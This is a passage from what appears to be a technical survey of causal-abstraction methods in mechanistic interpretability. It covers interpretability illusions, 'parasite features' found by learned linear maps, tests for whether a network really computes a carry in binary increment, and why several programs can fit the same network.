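A linear map has little capacity to memorize answers, but it can still combine unrelated parts of the network's activations. Swapping the value along a direction changes the output if the two inputs differ along that direction and moving along it affects later layers. A direction can meet both conditions because the network uses the value stored there. It can also meet them because one component differs between the inputs and another affects the output, even though the two components are unconnected when the network runs normally.

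### The dispute over interpretability illusions

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrated the problem with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden neurons hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is 0 on every input. Only the third neuron carries x to the output.

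Suppose we run the network on 1 and copy in the value along the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run on 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this result if the direction held x. But the difference between the inputs came from the disconnected neuron, and the swap changed the output by activating the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the answer is whichever of two names appears only once. Earlier research had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads and contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the repeated name's position,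 one in this MLP's hidden neurons and one in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Location | Learned direction | Without its disconnected part | Everything at the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

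The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect the rest of the model. Removing the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. They considered the residual-stream direction genuine, partly because the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it and the later heads' attention responds strongly to a similar direction.

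In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They pointed out that swapping the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in preference caused by a single component matters even if the answer stays the same, because several components usually share a signal.

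Wu and colleagues also argued that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it can reject good directions. In the small network, both sides agree that the third neuron carries x. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, since raising the third neuron by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part turns the direction into (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping x = 5 into a run with x = 1 along this direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

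This calculation does not rescale the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and the swap then gives 5 again. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but it removes the objection. The rescaled test also accepts (1, 1, 0), so this network is too small to show whether the test works. Wu and colleagues are still right that a direction a network really uses can have a disconnected part, because inputs make activations vary in many directions, including some that the next layer ignores.

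The two sides want different things from an explanation. Wu and colleagues hold that a program explains a network to the extent that it predicts the network's behavior under interventions, so several programs or alignments can be correct at once. They accept (1, 1, 0) as a second place to find x in the small network, because rotating the hidden layer turns the computation into x − x + x.

Makelov and colleagues require an explanation to describe how information travels through the model's components in ordinary runs. They admit that they have no definition of the true explanation and that the MLP could contain two signals that cancel out. They think this is unlikely because they found such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Their argument also implies that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such signals.

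The MLP direction changed so few answers that it would have failed an IIA test anyway. The dispute therefore did not settle whether a direction could score highly on that test while linking two unrelated things.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* shows that this can happen. It begins with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". We add one neuron that is −1 after a masculine subject and +1 after a feminine one. It has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. We then choose a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. If we copy the value along this halfway direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the verb is pushed towards the plural, as if the model used gender to choose between "is" and "are".

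The researchers call the first kind of direction discriminative, because it separates the inputs into two groups, and the second kind steering, because it changes the output. A parasite feature is an alignment that joins one direction of each kind, even though the two are causally independent in the network. Unlike in the earlier illusion, neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant, and the network may use each for a different purpose.

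General linear maps make it particularly easy to join them. A swap of one coordinate changes the activations like this:

`h_new = h_base + w (r · (h_source − h_base))`

The swap measures the difference between the inputs along r and moves the base along w. A rotation requires r = w, but an invertible linear map requires only r · w = 1, so w can be r plus any multiple of a steering direction perpendicular to r. A small difference between the inputs can then move the base a long way in the steering direction.

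The researchers prove that a suitable linear map exists if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group and with the distance the steering direction has to cover. They also assume that the network's ordinary outputs fit the program. A similar result for rotations needs a wider gap between the groups because a rotation cannot amplify the difference.

Causal independence is hard to define inside a network. The researchers offer two conditions that they consider sufficient in general but not necessary. The first, about the data, is that the two directions represent unrelated things, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The second, about the computation, is that moving along the discriminative direction does not shift the point at which the steering direction changes the output.

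They first looked for the gender rule in Pythia-1b, using a map that rotates the whole activation vector and then applies a linear map to two of the new coordinates. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 more. Swapping gender with this map strongly affected the verb, more than with a rotation alone. In Qwen2-1.5b, the swap multiplied the odds of the target verb by about 17 in the best layer, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the best result was about 12 with either map, so plain rotations may find parasite features too.

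The gender rule is easy to reject because the model's ordinary outputs contradict it. The second experiment is more worrying because it concerns the carry in two-digit addition, which *MIB* had proposed as a real variable. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right. Rotations had nevertheless failed to find a carry in the model, but the more flexible map found one.

The researchers then moved activations to points all over the plane that the map had found in layer 20. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but moving activations along the other, perpendicular diagonal changed the answer by 10. When they repeated this for genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

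Removing the plane from the activations barely affected addition. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and 99.12% after removing random planes. This suggests that the model doesn't need the plane, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

They also trained maps to make the carry change the answer by other amounts. For every number from 1 to 9, the swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time. In ordinary addition, a carry doesn't change the answer by 3, so this success must come from the map. A high score with this kind of map is therefore very weak evidence for a carry. This doesn't prove that the alignment for 10 is spurious, because the same kind of map could also connect a genuine carry to the wrong effect. The case that this alignment is parasitic rests mainly on the geometry and the removal test. The model may still compute a carry elsewhere or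 in another form.

### A carry that nothing reads

The same thing could happen in binary increment, even with a rotation. Suppose a network uses the program that finds the rightmost 0 and sends the finished first bit of the answer along the residual stream, past an MLP with two hidden neurons. One neuron, `spare`, holds the leftmost carry, but no later layer reads it. The other, `flip`, is 0 on every input. Moving `flip` more than 1/4 away from 0 in either direction would make later layers output the opposite of the finished bit.

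Take 101 as the base and 111 as the source. Both start with 1, but only the source has a leftmost carry. Under the carry program, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the first output bit from 1 to 0.

| Copied from the source | `spare` | `flip` | First output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `spare` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `flip` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| both neurons | 1 | 0 | 1 |
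| the coordinate along (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last swap gives the predicted output for all 64 pairs of three-bit numbers. It moves `flip` by half the difference between the two carries, so the output flips exactly when the carries differ. The IIA is 100%, even though deleting `spare` wouldn't change any of the network's answers.

The example is contrived because `flip` has to respond to movement in both directions. If it responded only to positive values, every swap that removes a carry would fail. It is more plausible that a network would store values it does not use. For example, Darade and Thorat's probes found a quotient that never reached the answer positions.

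Training could create the steering direction, so a control with an untrained network might not catch the problem. The low scores that Lu and colleagues got on such a network therefore don't rule out a parasite in the trained one.

### Following the value to where the network uses it

The fourth row of the table suggests a better check, which is to copy both neurons. The two inputs start with the same bit, so if the network read the carry from this MLP, copying both neurons should produce the source's first output bit, 0, but it does not. Copying along (1, 1) works only because it leaves out the movement along (1, −1), which would return `flip` to 0.

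Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, made this comparison at 18,221 locations in six small language models. At 16,489 of them, copying the state only along a direction that DAS had learned changed the output significantly more than copying the whole state did. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state instead of rewarding a larger effect, most of the excess disappeared.

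DAS had a significant effect at 4,300 locations where copying the whole state had none, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

Copying the whole state can also mislead. The earlier network that stores carry + bit and carry − bit does use the carry, but the test failed there because copying the state also copied the source's bit. The two inputs in each pair must therefore have the same bit. In the residual stream, the whole state may also include the finished answer, so copying it can produce the predicted output even if no later computation uses the carry.

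Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction belongs to the variable. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted also has a larger effect than the whole state, at 140.7% against 123.6%. Such an excess is a reason to investigate a direction further, but it does not prove the direction spurious.

More direct evidence comes from finding which component writes the value and which one reads it. For the carry, we would look for a head or MLP that writes it, then swap it only in a later component's input. The later component has to respond to the part of the learned direction that changes when the carry changes. Reading just any part of that direction is not enough, because the steering part of a parasite feature has readers too. In the example above, nothing reads `spare`, so the alignment fails.

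This is harder when many components share a signal. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found an IIA of about 48% for the name's position in the combined output of the attention heads, but 0% for each head separately. A coarser method holds all later attention patterns fixed during the swap. In the six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this removed 58% of DAS's total excess but only 10% of the total effect of copying whole states. Much of the excess therefore works by changing where the model attends, but genuine variables can work that way too.

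Lu and colleagues did not trace the carry in this way. Their learned directions resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, but they could still be mixtures of the carry and something else. For example, a direction halfway between the carry's direction and an unrelated steering direction has a similarity of 0.71 to the carry's direction, and intervening along it moves the steering coordinate by 0.5 times the difference in the carry. Lu and colleagues reported similarities of 0.83 to 0.91. If the rest of the direction is steering, the steering coordinate still moves by 0.46 times the difference in the carry at a similarity of 0.83, and by 0.38 times at 0.91.

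Another warning sign is a swap that produces activations unlike any the network normally has, such as a value of 1/2 in `flip`. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that DAS and other common methods often produce such activations even when their accuracy is high. But unusual activations can be harmless, and a parasite feature can produce activations that the network normally has on other inputs.

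### New inputs and rivals that should fail

If a direction only correlates with the carry, we can test it on inputs where the correlation fails. Suppose `spare` held the second input bit instead of the leftmost carry. The two are equal on six of the eight three-bit numbers, but not on 010 and 110, so swaps involving those numbers would expose the difference. Li and colleagues group inputs by whether swaps between them succeed, and their method could help find such cases in larger networks.

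New inputs cannot expose a direction that follows the carry perfectly but that no later part of the model uses. To expose other false alignments, the new inputs have to differ from the original ones in the right way. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on new names, objects and sentence templates, and it still had its effect. In another experiment, in *Parasite Features*, a map made Llama-3.1-8B's judgement of a review depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. On reviews with entirely new nouns and adjectives, swapping the topic still multiplied the odds of the intended judgement by about 37.

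Wu and colleagues are still right to ask for training on many examples and testing on separate ones. A direction trained on a single pair of facts may only make the model return the source's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the excess often disappeared when test sentences had a different construction from the training sentences, but persisted in many other held-out tests.

We can also check whether the same kind of map finds variables that should not work, as the maps that made a carry change the answer by 3 did. For binary increment, we could train a direction to flip the first output bit whenever the base and source differ in their last input bit. A change in the last bit does not always change the leftmost carry, so no program that adds 1 requires this behaviour. If the search succeeds anyway, its success with the carry is weak evidence that the model computes the carry.

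Such a control must be as easy to fit as the real variable. In the example network, this control would fail if the MLP had no neuron for the last input bit, although `spare` and `flip` would still give the carry a perfect score. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a successful intervention on a circuit gives researchers a way to control behaviour, but does not uniquely explain it until they rule out the alternatives. Showing that a few alternatives fail does not rule out all the others, especially those that use the same value as the carry program but compute the answer differently.

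## When several programs fit the same network

Even an alignment that survives all the checks described so far may not be the only correct description of a network. One researcher might find that a network computes a carry, and another that it finds the rightmost 0, and both could be right. Two descriptions conflict only if they predict different results for the same change to the network. By this standard, many of the differences between descriptions are harmless:

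| What differs | Example for adding 1 | Do the descriptions conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Names of values | a variable for "carry" or for "no carry" | no |
| Level of detail | the carry alone, or the carry and the search that finds it | no, if one simplifies the other |
| Location | the carry in an early layer or a later one | only if each is supposed to be the only place |
| Steps | two ways to combine the bit and the carry | yes |
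| Inputs covered | one method for even numbers, another for odd | no, if each covers only its own inputs |

### Names, detail and location

A program could instead use a variable that is 1 when there is no carry, and flip the bit when this variable is 0, without changing the predicted result of any swap. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, give a general condition for this kind of equivalence. If two alignments use the same groups of neurons and sort each group's activations into the same classes, they differ only in their names for the classes.

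Two programs don't conflict when one simplifies the other, because a network that implements the detailed program also implements the simpler one. But two detailed programs can conflict even if they share a simplification. The carry program and the school method, which computes each carry from the one to its right, become the same program if we keep only the leftmost carry. But setting the middle carry has different effects in the two programs.

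A shared simplification is weak evidence that two networks work in the same way. In the extreme case where any level of detail is allowed, Sun and Toneva prove that any two networks with the same outputs share a simplification, because the one-step program that goes straight from input to output fits both.

A program variable can also have several locations, such as successive layers of the residual stream. Anyone who wants to edit a carry, for example, needs to know every location that holds it. But the claim that the network computes a carry is true regardless of how many locations there are.

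### One variable for all the carries

Another program adds 1 by finding the position p of the rightmost 0, or setting p to 0 if there is none, and then flipping every bit from p on. For 101, p is 2, so the program flips the last two bits and returns 110.

The bit at position k flips exactly when p is at or before k, which is also when carry(k) is 1. If we look at only one position, we can therefore translate p into a carry, and every intervention has matching effects. At that position, the flip program is a more detailed version of the carry program. (This isn't true of the earlier rival that writes constants from p on, because changing p there overwrites the bit instead of flipping it.)

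The match fails when we look at all the positions together. On the input 110, p is 3 and the programs behave like this:

| Intervention | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 111 |
| set carry(1) to 1 | 011 |
| set p to 1 | 001 |

No value of p gives 011, because p cannot flip the first bit without also flipping the second. Constructive abstraction requires a separate group of low-level variables for each carry, but here all three carries depend on the same variable. So a network that stores p once and uses it everywhere runs the flip program and not the full carry program.

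The conflict disappears if each position computes its own copy of p. A RASP program would do this, since a RASP variable holds one value per position. Changing the copy at position 1 then flips only the first bit, and the flip program is a more detailed version of the carry program at every position.

Lu and colleagues scored the carry one position at a time. They could have got the same results from a network in which each answer position finds p and checks whether p is at or before it. Their description would not be wrong in that case, because such a network also computes a carry.

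### Two ways to build XOR

Both programs flip a bit under some condition, which amounts to an XOR. If we build XOR from AND, OR and NOT, there are at least two ways to do it. With A for the input bit and B for the carry, they are:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

An MLP with two hidden neurons can implement either version. In both, each neuron replaces a negative result with 0. In the OR-first version, the neurons compute A + B and A + B − 1, and the network outputs 1 if the first neuron's value minus twice the second's is above 1/2. In the other version, they compute A − B and B − A, and the network outputs 1 if the sum of their values is above 1/2.

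| A, B | Neurons in the OR-first network | Neurons in the other network | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The OR-first network has the same hidden activations for 0, 1 and 1, 0, so its hidden layer can't encode "A AND NOT B", which is false for the first input and true for the second. The other network has the same hidden activations for 0, 0 and 1, 1, so its hidden layer can't encode "A OR B". The two programs are incompatible descriptions of a hidden layer, since neither is a renamed or simplified version of the other.

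Under each program, the network still flips the bit if there is a carry. The programs conflict only when we break XOR into parts, so someone who just wants to know whether the network uses a carry can ignore the conflict.

### Searching tiny networks exhaustively

A network with only two hidden neurons is too small to contain both versions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied slightly larger networks and found that several programs often appeared to fit the same network. They were testing for identifiability, a term from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the chosen criteria.

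Their main example is an MLP trained to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. The network is small enough that they could try every way of assigning the intermediate variables of two candidate algorithms to groups of neurons. They found 159 assignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

They also started from the network instead of from an algorithm. They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 subnetworks that still computed XOR on their own. They then labelled each remaining neuron with a logic gate that fitted its activations. The subnetworks averaged 535.8 valid labellings each, or about 45,500 in total.

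The number of labellings is less worrying than it looks, because a labelling only has to fit the values that neurons take on ordinary inputs. In one published pair of labellings, two first-layer neurons compute NAND (not both inputs are 1) and NOR (neither input is 1). The labellings disagree only about whether a later neuron computes "NAND or NOR" or copies NAND. These two functions differ only when NOR is 1 and NAND is 0, which never happens on a real input.

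The 159 mappings all had to pass swaps, but the total includes both harmless differences and real conflicts. Méloux and colleagues list every mapping for another network of the same size. They tested 56 formulas for XOR and found 12 perfect mappings across four of them. Two of the four formulas only rename values in the other two, at the same neurons, which leaves two formulas and six mappings. One formula is the OR-first version above. The other computes XOR in the same way, then uses AND to combine the result with a second copy of "A OR B", which never changes the answer.

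These two formulas conflict. Each has a mapping that uses the same first-layer neuron for "A OR B", but the longer formula contains "A OR B" twice, and its mapping uses this neuron for the second copy and a different neuron for the first. Suppose we copy this neuron's activation from a run on 0, 1 into a run on 0, 0. Under the shorter formula, the output should become 1, but under the longer one it should stay 0, because the first copy of "A OR B" is still 0. The network can't do both, so at least one of these listed mappings must fail IIA as the paper defines it. We don't know how many of the 159 mappings have the same problem.

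In a larger set of networks of this size, trained on various logic gates, an average of 2.7 formulas fitted each network. This figure apparently includes renamed copies of the same formula, so probably only one or two distinct formulas fitted many of the networks.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of labellings rose from 38 to 910,000. Much of this growth could be in the number of locations, since a wider layer has more possible groups of neurons. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

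By contrast, when networks with three neurons per hidden layer were trained on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then stopped changing significantly. Méloux and colleagues expected this, because a network that computes more gates should have fewer spare neurons. Adding noise to the training inputs did not significantly change the number of perfect mappings.

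It is unclear how far these results apply to transformers. An MLP with two binary inputs has only four input combinations, which give 16 ordered pairs to swap between, so a wrong program can easily pass by chance. The increment network of Lu and colleagues has 65,536 possible inputs and uses the same weights at every position, so a wrong program has many more chances to fail. But the network also has far more places where a program could appear to fit.

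Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why. They trained a larger MLP to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working subnetworks in its last few layers alone. This is evidence that working subnetworks are not unique at a larger scale, but the experiment didn't involve swaps or candidate programs.

### Comparing networks without naming their program

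If many descriptions fit each network, it may be easier to ask whether two networks run the same program than to say which program it is. Sun and Toneva count two programs as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this definition, a program is equivalent to a renamed copy of itself, but usually not to its simplification, because more networks implement the simpler program.

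Their test, called congruity, compares activations:

1. Make a variant of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.
4. Repeat this with many variants.

If the two networks run different programs, each should be closer to its own variant. If they run the same program, each network's own variant should be closer only about half the time. The score is 0 if the network's own variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer exactly half the time.

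Sun and Toneva tried this on the 600 networks described earlier, which check that a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high, and pairs with different programs scored lower. Four of the six programs start by sorting the list. One of these then checks that the gaps between neighbours are all equal, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the two programs that look for duplicates. The partial score makes sense because the sorting programs share a simplification, which is to sort the list and then check it.

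Sun and Toneva also compared language models on indirect object identification, the task described earlier in which a sentence contains two names. Previous studies had found one procedure in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families, such as Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, scored higher than expected, and they are unsure why.

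The test on RASP programs may have been too easy. For each program, all 100 networks were trained to match the same compiled transformer, so they may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the program. Two networks that learned the carry program independently might store the carry differently and get a low score. The test also compares activations without checking how changing them affects the output. It could still help narrow down the candidate programs for a trained increment network if we compared that network with ones built to run the carry, averaging and flip programs.

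One network can also contain two programs. Sun and Toneva prove that we can combine any two networks with the same outputs into a third that runs both in parallel and averages their outputs, and that each original is an abstraction of the third. However, the proof compares each original with its own half of the third network. Changing a value in one half moves the average only partway, so a test on the final output could reject both abstractions.

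### Programs that hold for some inputs

A network that adds 1 to binary numbers might just change the last bit to 1 when the number is even, and search for the rightmost 0 only when it is odd. A single program without this split would describe the network badly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) therefore divides the inputs into groups and assigns each group a program that is active only for inputs from that group.

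One available program is trivial: it gives the answer in a single step without describing how to compute it. It fits every input, so an analyst can always raise IIA by assigning more inputs to it. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a combined program as the share of inputs assigned to the other programs, and look for the strongest combined program that reaches a chosen IIA.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then used DAS to look for each number, each sum of two numbers and the total. They could find all three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, no program except the trivial one fitted perfectly. The sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other two-number sums, probably because the causal mask lets the second number's position attend to the first number but not the third.

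Pîslar and colleagues infer that these middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. But a layer could instead hold an incomplete mixture of several quantities on every input, in which case dividing up the inputs would be misleading.

They chose the groups much as Li and colleagues did, by looking for sets of inputs where enough swaps between members succeeded. At layer 7, combined programs covered more inputs than single ones when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%, but combining made no difference at 80%.

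They repeated the experiment with logical expressions such as NOT (NOT X AND Y). A model could evaluate the brackets first or move the outer NOT inwards to get X OR NOT Y. At layer 10, one combination covered 75% of the 64 possible inputs with no failed swaps, while each of its parts covered at most 50%. Another combination covered 88%.

The 75% is weak evidence, as are some of Li and colleagues' groups, because a part of the network with no effect on the output passes every swap between inputs that share the variable's value. Each of these true-or-false variables is true for half of the inputs, so one program can cover 50% of inputs this way, and a second can cover half of the rest, for a total of 75%. Two programs could not reach 88% this way. The addition task is also less vulnerable to this problem, since no single value of the sum of the first two numbers occurs in more than 10% of inputs.

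Groups are more convincing if we can predict which one a new input belongs to. For adding 1, "even numbers" would be a meaningful group, but an arbitrary list of 20,000 numbers would not. Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the group in their experiment with a list of ten statements, where the hypothesis had worked for statements near the ends of the list. Among new inputs assigned to the well-explained group, the IIA was 90% when the classifier used only the statement's position, and 98% when it used features from a sparse autoencoder. So the boundary between inputs the hypothesis explains and those it doesn't corresponds to something in the model, not just to which swaps happened to succeed.

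### When learned variables are unique

So far, researchers have proposed the programs and then looked for their variables. Some methods instead learn the variables first, often as blocks of several coordinates. Different training runs can produce different coordinates for the same block. Zaghw and colleagues ask which differences between such representations are harmless.

Given a set of blocks, reversible changes within each block and reorderings of the coordinates provably preserve every constructive abstraction built on those blocks. Any reversible change that can't be built from these breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others.

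Suppose one block holds the carry and another holds the input bit. Replacing the carry with carry XOR bit, which is the output bit, is reversible but mixes the blocks. In the new coordinates, "set the carry to 0" becomes "copy the input bit into the output bit", which doesn't set anything to a fixed value. We also need both coordinates to work out the carry, so it no longer has its own block. The earlier trick that made a lookup table pass as the carry program used the same change of coordinates in reverse.

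Zaghw and colleagues also trained eleven small autoencoders on data generated from known factors, and kept the five that reconstructed the data accurately. They designed edits to a block of coordinates in one autoencoder and transferred the edits to the other four with little loss of accuracy. However, both the theorem and the experiment assume that we already know how the coordinates divide into blocks.

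In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) study how to find the high-level variables without starting from a hypothesis. They assume that the low-level variables affect one another only through a smaller number of hidden factors and prove that these factors form a causal abstraction.

The anchor assumption makes the factors unique up to simple changes such as renaming. Roughly, it requires each factor to have some low-level variables that influence only that factor, and others that only that factor influences. The earlier network that stores carry + bit in one neuron and carry − bit in another seems to violate this, because both neurons depend on both values. Trained transformers often spread variables over many neurons, so the assumption is probably unrealistic for them unless we first find better coordinates.

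### Whether we need a single explanation

Méloux and colleagues describe two possible responses when several programs fit the same network. A pragmatist would accept several explanations as long as each helps us predict or control the network. Physicists likewise accept both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who insists on a single explanation needs stricter criteria. For example, an explanation might have to show that the parts of the network it leaves out have no causal role.

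The comparison with mechanics works well for renamed values, but not for the two XOR programs, which predict different results for some swaps. When two programs conflict like this, we can run those swaps on the network instead of accepting both programs.

The pragmatic view is most useful for programs that differ in detail, because the right amount of detail depends on the question. The carry is enough to predict whether one particular bit will flip. But to predict what mistakes the network will make on long numbers, we need to know which program it runs. If it stores p once for all positions and gets it wrong, it will write a whole run of wrong bits, whereas an error in one carry affects only one bit. The network's mistakes would therefore also be evidence of which program it runs.

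Simplicity is not a very reliable way to choose between programs that pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is reason enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. The two XOR networks above show how a tie can arise, since each needs exactly two hidden neurons.

If we prefer simpler programs, we also favour those that leave out detail. The simplest program that fits is always the trivial one, so we have to set the level of detail before we compare programs.

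Even then, the ranking can depend on the programming language. The original RASP can only average over the positions it selects, so the natural way to find p takes two attention steps. The first identifies the 0 that has no 0 after it, and the second sends its position everywhere. The carry program needs only one attention step. But if the language can also take a maximum, as RASP-L can, one step can find p (ignoring the causal mask), and the carry program loses its advantage.

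Preferring short programs would be easier to justify if training tended to produce them. Zhou and colleagues' results on longer inputs give some reason to think it does, at least for programs that are short in RASP-L, so simplicity is a sensible guide to which programs to test first. It is a weaker reason to choose between two programs that have both passed, because trained networks do not always use the shortest method.

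The case for leaving out steps that do nothing is better. Pîslar and colleagues note that we can keep adding useless steps to any algorithm, so every task has infinitely many algorithms. But a network can still compute a step that never changes the answer on ordinary inputs. In the longer XOR formula, the second copy of "A OR B" looks useless, yet a network that contained it would respond differently if we changed one copy and left the other alone. A swap can show whether the step is there, so we don't need simplicity to decide.
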